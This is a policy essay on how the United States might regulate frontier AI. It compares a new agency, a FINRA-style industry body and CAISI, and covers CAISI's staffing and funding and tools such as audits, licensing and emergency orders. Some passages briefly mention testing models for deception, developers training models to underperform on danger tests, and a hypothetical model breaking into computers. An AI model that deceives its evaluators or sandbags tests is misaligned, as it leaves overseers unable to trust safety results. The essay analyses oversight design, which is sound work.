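Congress could avoid all these mismatches by creating an agency with exactly the powers it needs, and without unrelated duties such as promoting exports or intercepting phone calls. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block unsafe models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

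Verma and colleagues propose a US Agency for Artificial Intelligence that would leave research alone and certify systems before deployment, with light duties for low-risk systems and a review board for the riskiest. The proposal shows how hard it is to design an agency from nothing. The agency is supposed to be as independent as the Federal Reserve, but a "Secretary of AI" would lead it, and the president can fire a cabinet secretary at will. Both the House and the Senate would confirm the board's members, though the Constitution gives that role to the Senate alone. One passage has the board evaluate "all AI systems" before certification, which would overload it with low-risk products. And because the agency would regulate only deployment, a dangerous model that a developer used in-house might escape regulation.

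Better drafting could fix most of that, but a new agency would still take time to set up. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later with powers and staff it took over from older agencies. The Senate did not confirm a director until 2013. Opponents can also focus their efforts on an agency with a single mission, and in February 2025 the bureau's acting head told its staff to stop nearly all their work.

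### A body run by the industry

The most discussed alternative to these is a self-regulatory body, which the industry pays for and a government agency supervises. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

FINRA is a private non-profit. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and settles disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Its more than 3,000 member firms fund it through fees that depend on factors such as their revenue and number of brokers. Its board must have more governors from outside the industry than from inside it.

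The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA closely. FINRA must submit its proposed rules to the SEC, and most of them need approval. SEC staff inspect FINRA, and the SEC can remove its officers. A broker that FINRA fines or suspends can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. FINRA's power over brokers comes from a federal law that generally forbids a firm to deal in securities with the public unless it belongs to an association like FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels is out of business.

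Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI on 14 July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggests that the United States set up a standards body funded mostly by industry. The body would use a set of tests to decide which models count as frontier, and developers of those models would at first share them voluntarily for review "up to 30 days before release". It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to check models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception, and would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

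Judged against the ten entries of a specification, Hassabis's proposal is better than most. It names a kind of body, a trigger, some evidence and a source of money. Some of its wording is loose. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer could comply by handing over its model two days before release. Hassabis writes that the board would include independent experts, while Axios reports that he envisions an independent majority, which is a much stronger safeguard. The review is also tied to release, so it could come too late for the self-improving AI systems he worries about, which a developer would probably run in-house first.

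The idea quickly found support in government. Three days later, a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan. The story left unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it, and what the SEC would do about AI companies. The uncertainty about the SEC's role is a large gap, because the agency's expertise is in securities and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public at the time.

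### Five questions about the plan

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy raise five questions that the FINRA model leaves open. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

The first concern about an industry-funded regulator such as FINRA is independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings were often far too generous. The comparison is a little unfair to FINRA, because bond issuers could switch to a more lenient rating agency, whereas brokers can't switch to a more lenient FINRA. It fits private auditors chosen by the developers they audit much better. But an AI body would depend heavily on each developer's fees because it would have so few members. If all members paid equal fees,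 losing one would reduce a regulator's income by about 0.03% if it had 3,000 members, but by 20% if it had five. Nguyen and colleagues propose using no industry money to define what "safe" means, spending it on shared testing equipment instead, and holding developers to commitments of several years that cover both money and access.

National security is harder, because FINRA offers no guide to it. Brokers' accounts are confidential, but they don't contain anything as dangerous as instructions for attacking a power grid. A body that tested every leading model before release could hold such information, which would make it a prime target for foreign spies. If the government classified everything, the body would become an arm of the intelligence agencies without their protections. If it classified too little, the body might avoid testing for the most dangerous capabilities. Nguyen and colleagues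 propose setting the disclosure rules before there are any findings. Ratings would be public, developers would receive confidential reports, and a small group with clearances would see the classified details.

The body may also lack legitimacy. Officials in Brussels or Seoul might not accept safety certificates from a group of American companies, and Americans might not accept them if the group never looked at privacy or employment. The suggested remedy is to reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups and to protect funding for work on rights. This would probably help abroad, but it would also expand the body's responsibilities before it had shown that it could handle the narrower ones. A board that has to agree about both employment and bioweapons may also take longer to act on either.

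The body would need access to models and people who can test them. Developers now grant access case by case, under non-disclosure agreements, and most of the people who can test a frontier model properly work for the companies. The last question is how to measure danger. Nobody has a settled method, tests go out of date, and a certificate can become wrong when the developer updates the model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want the body to certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, and to admit that its early results are provisional. That admission is honest, but it creates a problem for Hassabis's second stage, because a government that bans a product for failing a provisional test will have trouble defending the ban in court.

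### What became of it

The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration.

The companies went ahead without the government. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one. According to details Stan relayed later that month, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing before release and for reporting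 incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would have no government oversight, and nobody had said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

This arrangement lacks the two things that make FINRA work, a legal requirement to join and supervision by a government agency. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave and go on selling its models, and no agency would check whether members were writing rules to suit themselves or to burden smaller rivals. In *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, an essay for the Roosevelt Institute think tank, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies. Without supervision, a coordinated slowdown would also be legally risky, because competitors who agree to hold back products could face an antitrust case.

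The executive order would have left the first of these problems largely unsolved. A president can set up a voluntary scheme and tell federal agencies to buy only from its members, but generally only Congress can forbid a company from selling to other customers.

Even with self-regulation, the government would have to understand AI. In 2024, in a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body can't wield that much government power unchecked. An AI body with the power to keep a model off the market would face the same objection. Some agency would have to review its decisions, and the review would be a formality unless the agency's reviewers could tell a good test from a bad one.

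### Cooperation, secrecy and the president

Developers voluntarily give CAISI models with their safeguards removed. If the same testers could also fine developers, the developers' lawyers would want to approve every file before sharing it. Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. Pilots who make a mistake can report it in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before passing on the lessons. NASA runs the scheme instead of the FAA because pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that can suspend their licences.

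Still, if companies cooperate only while it does them no harm, the developer with the most to hide is the most likely to stop. Congress could make access compulsory, as it has for many other inspectors, and leave penalties to a different body. Calder would still be less frank than under a voluntary scheme, because it would know that a bad result might stop the release, whichever body ordered it. A sensible compromise would be to keep reports of near misses confidential, as NASA does, and share the results of compulsory release tests with the body that decides on the release.

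Secrecy involves a similar trade-off. A public agency without security clearances can explain its decisions, but it can't test for some of the worst dangers. If a security agency runs those tests, the public has to take the results on trust, and the agency may be unable to show even the developer why its model failed. The classified part of the work should therefore be as small as possible. For example, cleared staff at a weapons laboratory could test a model for nuclear risks and report the result to a civilian agency, which would make the decision and publish its unclassified reasons.

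How independent the regulator should be from the president is as much a legal question as a political one. The removal of Burns and the advisers' struggle over Anthropic's models are good reasons to want some independence. Congress has traditionally provided it by creating commissions whose members the president can dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved such protection for the FTC in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, but has since narrowed that ruling. It struck down the protection of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director in 2020, in *Seila Law v. CFPB*. In 2025 it let President Trump remove members of two labour boards and then an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, while their cases continued. It took up *Trump v. Slaughter* to decide whether to overrule the 1935 precedent, and at the hearing that December most of the justices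 seemed inclined to side with the president.

The drafters of an AI bill should not rely entirely on protecting commissioners from dismissal, whatever *Slaughter* leaves of the old rule. The Federal Reserve is a poor model, because in the labour-board case the Court set it apart as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". Even if the president can dismiss an agency's commissioners, a statute can set deadlines, make the agency publish its test results and reasons, let outsiders sue when it ignores its own evidence, and leave state attorneys general free to act. A private body is also somewhat independent of the White House, but less than it seems, because the agency that must supervise it answers to the president.

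### Dividing the work

The table compares the candidates on six functions. It shows what each could do about frontier models under current law or, for the last two, under the plans described above.

| Body | Set standards | Test | Approve | Investigate | Punish | Respond in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary ones | Yes, if developers agree | No | Only if developers agree | No | Advice |
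| Export-control bureau | For exports | Needs help | Exports only | Export violations | Yes, for export violations | Fast, through exports |
| NSA | For military and intelligence systems | Yes, including secret tests, if developers agree | No | Foreign threats | No | Warnings and technical help |
| Energy Department | For nuclear secrets | Yes, including secret tests, if developers agree | No | Leaks of nuclear secrets | Through prosecutors | Technical help |
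| FTC | Slowly, for consumer protection | Little ability | No | Yes, and can compel documents | Yes, often only after an earlier order | Must usually go to court |
| States | Yes, unless Congress cancels them | Little ability | Possible, but no frontier law does it | Yes | Yes | Must usually go to court |
| New agency | If Congress says so | If Congress says so | If Congress says so | If Congress says so | If Congress says so | If Congress says so |
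| The developers' own authority | For members | Could certify auditors | No legal power | Members, if they agree | Unsettled | Could ask members to stop |

No existing body can do more than about half of this job well. Almost none can approve or block a domestic release, so giving the government that power would take a new statute, whichever body is chosen. More of them can test models, but they mainly lack a right to see them.

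A new agency could do every part of the job, but it would then have to investigate its own mistakes. Suppose it tests and approves Calder 4, and a customer later uses the system to shut down a hospital network. Its investigators would then have to judge whether their own colleagues had missed the danger. This is why the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is separate from the FAA, which certifies the planes. Congress took the board out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely. The board also can't fine anyone, which makes it easier for airlines to talk to it.

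For Calder 4, this division might work as follows. CAISI, which has a legal right to test the model, reports that the model's safeguards fail. A weapons laboratory checks the nuclear questions. An official elsewhere in the Commerce Department decides by a deadline whether Calder may release the model, and publishes the reasons. If Calder releases it anyway, government lawyers take the company to court. If something goes wrong, a small separate board finds out why, and its report covers the official and CAISI as well as Calder. No office has to judge its own work, and a president who wanted to protect a favoured company would have to pressure several offices, some of which publish their findings. Nguyen and colleagues would apply the same principle within the standards body by having separate groups define safety, build the testing tools and run the tests.

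Dividing the work has drawbacks. Five offices need more specialists than one, and all five would recruit from the same small group. Some problems may also be no office's responsibility. The United States already divides these functions, by accident. As a result, in June the testers and the people with the power to block a model barely affected one another. A deliberate division needs rules about who must send what to whom, and by when.

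It also needs an exception for emergencies. If Calder 4 starts breaking into computers on a Friday night, five offices can't spend the weekend deciding which of them is responsible. The statute could let one named official order an immediate halt on the testers' advice. The order would lapse after two weeks unless the body that normally decides renewed it.

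## Testing whether a body has the capacity

Giving CAISI the legal right to test every frontier model would not give it more people to do the testing. The answers to six questions show whether a body could use the powers a proposal would give it. Who on its staff could personally test a frontier model? What salaries can it offer, and how long does it take to hire someone? How much funding does it have, and until when? Does it have the computing power to run the models? Can it get access to them in time, including the ones a developer only uses in-house? And could it stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them?

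Much of the evidence is public, in budgets, pay scales and job adverts. CAISI is the obvious body to apply the questions to, because many American proposals would have it do the testing.

### People and pay

NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six small teams, including one for cyberattacks and one for chemical and biological risks, and counts seventeen tasks that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan gave the centre. None of the teams was hiring when NIST updated the page on 30 September 2026. People have also been leaving, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head in July. He was still doing both jobs in November.

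The careers page gives no headcount, but CAISI's budget puts a rough limit on how many people it can employ. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which would pay for about 28 of them and leave almost nothing for computers.

Those people could earn far more elsewhere. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists the 2025 ceilings on federal pay as $195,200 for ordinary salary and $250,600 for total pay with bonuses. The 2026 ceilings are about 1% higher. The median software engineer at the AI companies in its comparison earned more than $500,000. A recruit from one of those companies would usually also have to sell most of their shares in it, and the shares may matter more to an early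 employee than the salary.

Some people will accept this because they think the work is important. The government's Tech Force, which offers one- or two-year technical jobs, received 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month for about 1,000 places. But expressing interest takes little effort, and few of those people could test a frontier model for biological dangers.

Ordinary federal hiring is also slow and has rigid rules for ranking candidates. Agencies can skip most of these rules for technical AI jobs until 2028, so the America First Policy Institute considers attracting good candidates a bigger problem than selecting them. Staff who handle classified material also need a security clearance, which can take months. The best measure of hiring speed is the number of days between the job advert and the new employee's first useful day at work.

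### Money

Nobody in Washington seems to know how much funding CAISI needs. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a June committee meeting on a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law. Under the bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026), the centre would measure risks to national and economic security, help companies and agencies share information, and support American leadership in AI. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the funding in the bill "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide five times as much, but withdrew it because he couldn't yet say what the right amount was.

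IFP estimated the cost of each of the centre's existing tasks. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, estimated the cost of a much larger centre with 80 to 150 technical staff and its own secure computers. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed a small funding increase for fiscal year 2027, part of which would have to go to grants for making AI chips more secure.

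| Amount a year | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | What Congress provided for 2026 | Roll Call |
| About $15 million | The 2026 operating budget, counting a share of a $10 million loan from another federal fund | IFP |
| Up to $15 million | The House committee's proposal for 2027 | House Appropriations Committee |
| $20 million | The limit in Obernolte's bill, for 2027 to 2032 | Roll Call |
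| $26 million | The cost of basic tests and standards only | IFP |
| $27 million | The White House's request for 2027 | IFP |
| $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | The cost of the enlarged centre | Federation of American Scientists |
| $84 million | The cost of all the tasks it already has | IFP |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | Roll Call |

Only the first two rows show money that CAISI has had. The $20 million would be an authorisation, which lets Congress spend up to that amount but doesn't provide it. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so the budget may have fallen since October. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a stopgap law is funding the government until 11 December 2026, and Congress has not settled the amounts for the rest of the year.

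The three estimates for a fully equipped centre are similar, which is mildly reassuring, though all of them come from people who want a bigger CAISI. They also cover only an office that tests and advises. An agency that had to write binding rules and defend them in court would also have to pay for lawyers and inspectors.

The shortage is partly the administration's choice. IFP says that roughly 70% of NIST's main research account of about $1.1 billion is flexible. Moving a tenth of the flexible part to CAISI would bring its funding close to $84 million without a new law, although NIST's other laboratories would lose that money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, has told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

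### Computing power, access and security

Testing a model takes much less computing power than training one. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a testing centre would need 128 to 512 top-end chips, whereas Meta trained one of its 2024 models on 16,000. IFP budgets computing at 8% of staff costs. That may be too little now that models work as agents on long tasks, because testers have to try many set-ups to find out what an agent can do.

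Security is harder than buying the chips. Some tests need the model's weights, and a body that stores weights from several developers becomes an attractive target for spies. The Federation of American Scientists wants a core facility that is cut off from outside networks and able to resist attacks by foreign governments, with less sensitive tests running on the Energy Department's computers. The core facility would take a long time to build and probably accounts for much of the set-up cost. The Federation concludes that without it the centre could not safely hold weights, which would severely limit its tests.

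The cheaper option is to test each model on the developer's own computers. The weights stay where they are, but the developer may be able to see the test questions and train its next model to answer them. The testers also couldn't use secret questions about nuclear weapons. A proposal should therefore say where the tests will run, since this affects the cost and what the tests can find.

A body with a signed access agreement may still get only three days with a model, or be able to send it questions but not examine its internal workings. Access may also come only shortly before release, by which time the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months. Even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend the country's power grids and water systems, still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP.

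### Britain and the European Union

According to ABC News, CAISI's $10 million budget is about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which would put the British budget at around $80 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. This looks too high, because the American federal government spends roughly four times as much as the British government. Matching $80 million would therefore take a little over $300 million, which is still about thirty times what CAISI gets.

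Britain set up an AI taskforce in 2023 with £100 million. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who reported directly to the prime minister. When he arrived, he found only one full-time frontier AI researcher in the department. The institute that grew out of the taskforce had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. It recruited a few well-known researchers early, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and others wanted to work with them. It also pays technical staff a large allowance on top of the normal civil service salary, so its 2025 job adverts offered up to £145,000.

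That is about $190,000, slightly less than the American ceiling for an ordinary salary, so the ceiling can't fully explain why CAISI is so much smaller. Britain benefits from London salaries being lower than San Francisco's, but its institute has also had more money and steadier political support. A researcher deciding whether to leave a company can reasonably ask whether the new job will exist in a year, and CAISI's quick turnover of directors in 2026 would have given them little reassurance.

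The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they were not all available to test frontier models, because the office also funds research and encourages businesses to use AI. It started with about €46.5 million, mostly moved from other programmes. As part of the European Commission, it normally has to hire EU citizens on the Commission's terms. In 2025 it offered about €9 million in contracts for outside specialists to help it assess risks from the most capable models. The office has a smaller pool of skilled testers than the British institute, but it has legal powers that the institute lacks.

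### How many evaluators?

This rough calculation uses an illustrative workload to estimate what a duty to test every release would require. Suppose developers release 36 frontier models a year, counting major updates, or about seven from each of five companies. If each test takes 40 person-weeks, such as ten people working for four weeks, the total is 1,440 person-weeks a year. The office would need about 33 evaluators, each working 44 weeks a year. At IFP's figure of $350,000 each, they would cost about $11.5 million, more than Congress gave CAISI for everything in 2026.

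Thirty-three people would still be too few, because releases don't arrive evenly. Two releases in the same four weeks would need 20 people, and three would need 30. With holidays and training, only about 28 of the 33 would be at work in a typical week, so the office could handle two reviews together but not three. If the 36 releases came at random, three or more would overlap about half the time.

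Vacancies make this worse. If a quarter of the evaluators leave each year and the office takes nine months to replace each one, about six posts will be empty at any time. The remaining 27 people can test about 30 models, so six go without a full review. A shortage of one speciality can also limit the number of reviews. If each review needs two virus experts and the office has three, it can run only one full review at a time, however many programmers it has.

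The calculation also leaves out the people who design the tests. IFP allots $24.6 million to developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million to running tests and monitoring the field. A proposal that includes only the staff who run the tests could therefore miss more than half the cost.

### When the deadline lapses

If a regulator falls behind, the effect depends heavily on what the law says about missed deadlines. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, would require a CAISI evaluation before the release of the most capable models, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without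 penalty.

In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that the law guarantees only that an evaluation happens, since CAISI can't stop a release. The deadline removes even that guarantee when CAISI is overloaded, so the rule binds developers only as far as the evaluators keep up.

Suppose CAISI has ten evaluators free, enough to test only one model in the four weeks allowed. If Calder and a rival submit models on the same day, one of those models can legally go on sale untested. A developer that expected a bad result could submit its model in a busy week on purpose, or submit three versions at once.

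An advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that a slow or hostile office can't ban a model by never answering. Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor out of the decision is a legitimate aim, but suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Congress could, for example, allow one extra month and then make CAISI publish a list of the dangers it had not tested for, so that customers and insurers would at least know those dangers had not been checked.

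Deadlines can also make the tests worse. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that medicines the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. An office under pressure to finish may skip slow tests, which for AI could include those for rare behaviour. Its record would still look excellent if judged only by whether it finished reviews on time.

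### What the remedies cost in independence

Paying more is the remedy that compromises independence least. The government can already exceed its normal pay limit for a few jobs through a procedure called critical position pay. The America First Policy Institute also proposes letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal rules on recruitment and pay. Khan notes that faster hiring, which OpenAI's blueprint emphasises, would not by itself close the gap with industry.

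Better pay would mainly attract people from the frontier developers, and some of them will hope to go back. Khan therefore wants rules that keep staff out of cases involving a former employer and make them wait before joining a company they have tested. But a two-year wait is long in this industry and may deter these recruits. A shorter wait with full pay would cost money but lose fewer of them.

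Secondments, in which someone works for the government temporarily and then returns to their employer, are quicker. Federal agencies can already borrow staff from universities, non-profits and certain research centres, and the lender may share the cost. The America First Policy Institute proposes more exchanges with companies and a part-time reserve whose members could work for the government up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. These arrangements could work well for teaching officials to use AI, but they would be a bad way to staff release tests, because an engineer on loan from Calder would see a rival's unreleased model and then go back to Calder. University researchers pose less of this risk, though many consult for the same companies or receive grants from them.

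Fees on developers would easily fund the agency. If five companies shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million, or 2% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. But an agency may come to treat the companies that fund it as customers. Drug companies have paid the FDA fees since 1992, and the fees now cover most of the cost of reviewing their medicines. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years, which gives the companies influence over how fast it works. Congress could reduce this danger for AI by setting the fee in the statute, making it the same whether a model passes or fails, and giving the companies no say in the testing methods.

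Voluntary gifts are worse than compulsory fees because a donor can stop giving. IFP supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, which could accept money from industry and charities to fund fellowships and joint projects. IFP would still have Congress pay for the core work, which seems like the right division.

An agency could also hire private firms to run the tests. Khan doubts that the United States needs a new industry of certified assessors when there are only about five frontier developers. Certifying private assessors makes sense when the government has more assessments than it can handle. With so few companies, government testers might start sooner and would be easier to keep independent. Contractors are still useful for rare skills or busy months, as long as the agency chooses and pays them, but a firm that also works for developers will be reluctant to displease those clients.

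AI tools might help most with the tedious work. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was flawed. If software halved the 40 person-weeks, 33 evaluators could in principle test 72 models a year. But the best tools come from the companies under review, and a Calder model that checks Calder 4 may share its blind spots. The agency could use a rival's model, or an open-weight model on its own computers, and have people recheck a random sample of the results. It would still need another way to make developers hand over their in-house models.

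### Capacity first, or powers first?

Many people who accept all this conclude that Congress should build the expertise first and grant powers later. OpenAI's blueprint takes this position, and there is a good argument for it. An office given a power before it can use it will produce long delays or worthless approvals, and its early mistakes may discredit the whole idea. Khan is particularly worried about Congress cancelling state laws before the federal replacement works, which would leave a period with neither in force.

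CAISI's history only partly supports the usual reply that budgets and staff follow mandates. Legislators rarely pay for an office with nothing it must do, and good people prefer jobs where their findings matter. But CAISI already has seventeen tasks and has not received the money to carry them out. Britain built a strong institute without legal power to demand a model, because a prime minister wanted the institute.

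The reply works better when leaving a mandate unfunded hurts someone powerful. The drug industry, for example, agreed to pay the FDA fees for more reviewers because slow reviews were keeping new medicines off the market. Calder's lobbyists will likewise ask Congress to fund the evaluators if a missed deadline keeps Calder 4 off the market, but they have no reason to if a missed deadline lets Calder release the model. So the blueprint's deadline rule would weaken the incentive to build the capacity that the blueprint calls for.

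Congress can start different powers at different times. A right to see models and test results takes few staff to use and helps an office learn, so it could start at once. The power to block could start on a fixed date, and the same law could fund evaluators and grant a temporary power for clear emergencies until then. Similarly, the European Union put developers' duties into force in August 2025 and the AI Office's enforcement powers a year later. A fixed date is better than a promise to act once the office is ready, because the people who control the office's budget could keep it from ever being ready. State laws should stay in force until the federal office has shown that it can do the work.

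## Matching the power to the problem

A well-staffed office can still have the wrong power for the problem. A rule that makes Calder test Calder 4 before its June release won't help if a foreign intelligence service copies the model from the company's servers in February. The main powers range from making a developer disclose what it does to ordering it to stop, and the milder ones mostly supply information that the stronger ones depend on. Lawsuits and insurance are a separate route, in which courts and insurers do much of what a regulator would otherwise do.

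### Disclosure and incident reports

A disclosure rule requires a developer to write down how it handles risks and share the document. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency rules, which make the developer publish the document, from reporting rules, which make it inform an agency. Academics and journalists can check what a company publishes, but a confidential report can include details that would help a thief if published. The laws in California and New York mostly require publication. The EU's code of practice for developers calls for more detail, some of which goes only to the AI Office. An agency can use incident reports to investigate what has gone wrong or warn other developers.

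Reporting takes little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that a federal rule the Biden administration proposed but never finalized would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

Disclosure prevents harm only indirectly, by embarrassing a careless developer or alerting someone with more power. The agency has to know enough to notice what a report leaves out. Even then, a developer can report truthfully that its precautions are poor, and nobody can make it improve them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which signed the September letter to the Senate, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the top three companies have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises since 2024, and that no outside rule prevented it.

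### Whistleblowers

Suppose Calder reports that it ran every planned test, and an engineer there knows it skipped two. Whistleblower protection bars Calder from firing or otherwise punishing the engineer for telling an agency. The agency can then ask for the missing results.

California law already protects most employees of frontier companies to some extent if they report that someone broke a law. But few laws cover frontier development, so a company can do something very dangerous without breaking one. California's 2025 statute protects some disclosures about catastrophic risk, but only by employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" it. A data-centre technician who noticed someone copying Calder 4 might not qualify. Winter and Bullock favour the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would cover reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to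 public safety.

The agency needs a secure way to receive the report and someone who can judge it, but it doesn't need to know about the danger in advance. Whistleblower protection is useless, however, if nobody inside the company has noticed the problem, or if those who have noticed would rather stay quiet so they can keep their shares.

### Audits

An auditor can investigate without waiting for a tip. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law published in August 2026, distinguishes two kinds of check. In a compliance check, examiners determine whether Calder follows its own safety plan, so a developer can pass with a plan that requires very little. In an adequacy check, they determine whether the plan is good enough.

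Examiners should look at the company as well as its models. Tests on a model can show that it became dangerous and the company did nothing, while interviews and records can show that nobody ran the tests. Audits are therefore useful against false claims and sloppy practice, including weak security, but auditors need access to staff and systems and a clear standard to judge them against. An audit can also become a mere review of paperwork, especially if the auditor hopes the developer will hire it again next year.

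### Standards: fixed rules and general duties

A binding standard sets out what developers must do, and the agency penalises a developer that does less. The standard can be a fixed rule, such as "keep the model's weights on computers that no outside network can reach", or a general duty, such as "take reasonable care to prevent theft".

Calder's engineers can follow the fixed rule without a lawyer, and an inspector can check whether they have. But whoever writes the rule must already know the right precaution, and the rule may go out of date. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to anticipate the future of home taping. Personal computers made the Act mostly obsolete almost at once. A general duty still applies when technology changes, but Calder has to guess what it requires, and the agency may have to prove in court that Calder guessed wrong.

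Management-based rules and if-then rules are compromises. Under a management-based rule, a developer must have a plan to reduce a risk but can choose the measures. Under an if-then rule, a specific duty applies only once a set condition is met. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its developer must protect the weights against foreign governments. The regulator doesn't have to predict when a model will be able to do that, but it needs a reliable test for it, and a developer may be tempted to train its models to do badly on the test.

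Fixed rules suit problems that engineers already understand, such as computer security. Nobody knows which precautions would keep a much more capable model under control, so a detailed rule could require every company to make the same mistake.

### Licensing

Licensing works like the FDA's approval of medicines. Calder submits an application with its evidence and may not go ahead until the agency agrees. The agency can attach conditions to the licence and withdraw it later. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe nuclear power as the intensive version of licensing. Each plant needs its own operating licence and is inspected constantly, and its staff need security clearances and formal training.

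Licensing can stop a dangerous model from reaching the public, which matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them. It also requires the most knowledge, because the agency has to judge a model before many people have used it. The agency can err by approving a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one. Winter and Bullock object that a rule forbidding anything not proved harmless would ban the most powerful AI for the foreseeable future. That is a good argument against requiring proof, but a licensing law could require less, such as evidence that the risk is acceptably low.

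The United States already has something like licensing, even without a licensing law. In June 2026, the government restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. By August, ARI was reporting that the administration regularly prevented releases using unspecified criteria. A licensing statute would at least have to specify what a developer must show.

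### Limits on the pace of development

A legislature could cap the computing power used to train a model and raise the cap on a schedule, or make developers wait between generations of models. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues for slowing down because nobody knows how to reliably keep people in control of the most capable systems. Today's models can hack into technology companies' secure systems but are not yet willing or able to disable the power grid of the north-eastern United States. A pause now could allow time to find better safeguards before models become willing and able to do that.

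This instrument has the unusual advantage that the regulator only has to count chips or days, and doesn't need to know which model is dangerous. For the same reason, it delays harmless models as much as harmful ones. Developers outside the country can also carry on, and LawAI acknowledges that Chinese companies would if only American ones stopped.

A cap on computing power also weakens with time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that the efficiency of AI algorithms improves by around 400% a year. At close to that rate, models would keep improving under a fixed cap.

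### Emergency orders

The strongest power is to order an immediate stop. In ARI's design, a statute names the senior officials who may issue such an order, on the advice of technical staff. The order can halt a model's development, its use inside the company or its release, and it can recall a model already in use. It lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. In that case it stays in force, up to a fixed limit, while the court conducts a quick review. To uphold the order, the court must find substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent.

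An emergency order can limit a disaster that has begun if officials find out in time, but it can't retrieve stolen or published model weights. Officials might also use it against a company they dislike, which is why Winter and Bullock chose not to recommend broader emergency powers. They cite the War Department's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against an American company over a contract negotiation. ARI's 72-hour limit makes such abuse harder because a judge soon asks for evidence, though even three days off the market could spoil a launch.

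### Courts and insurers

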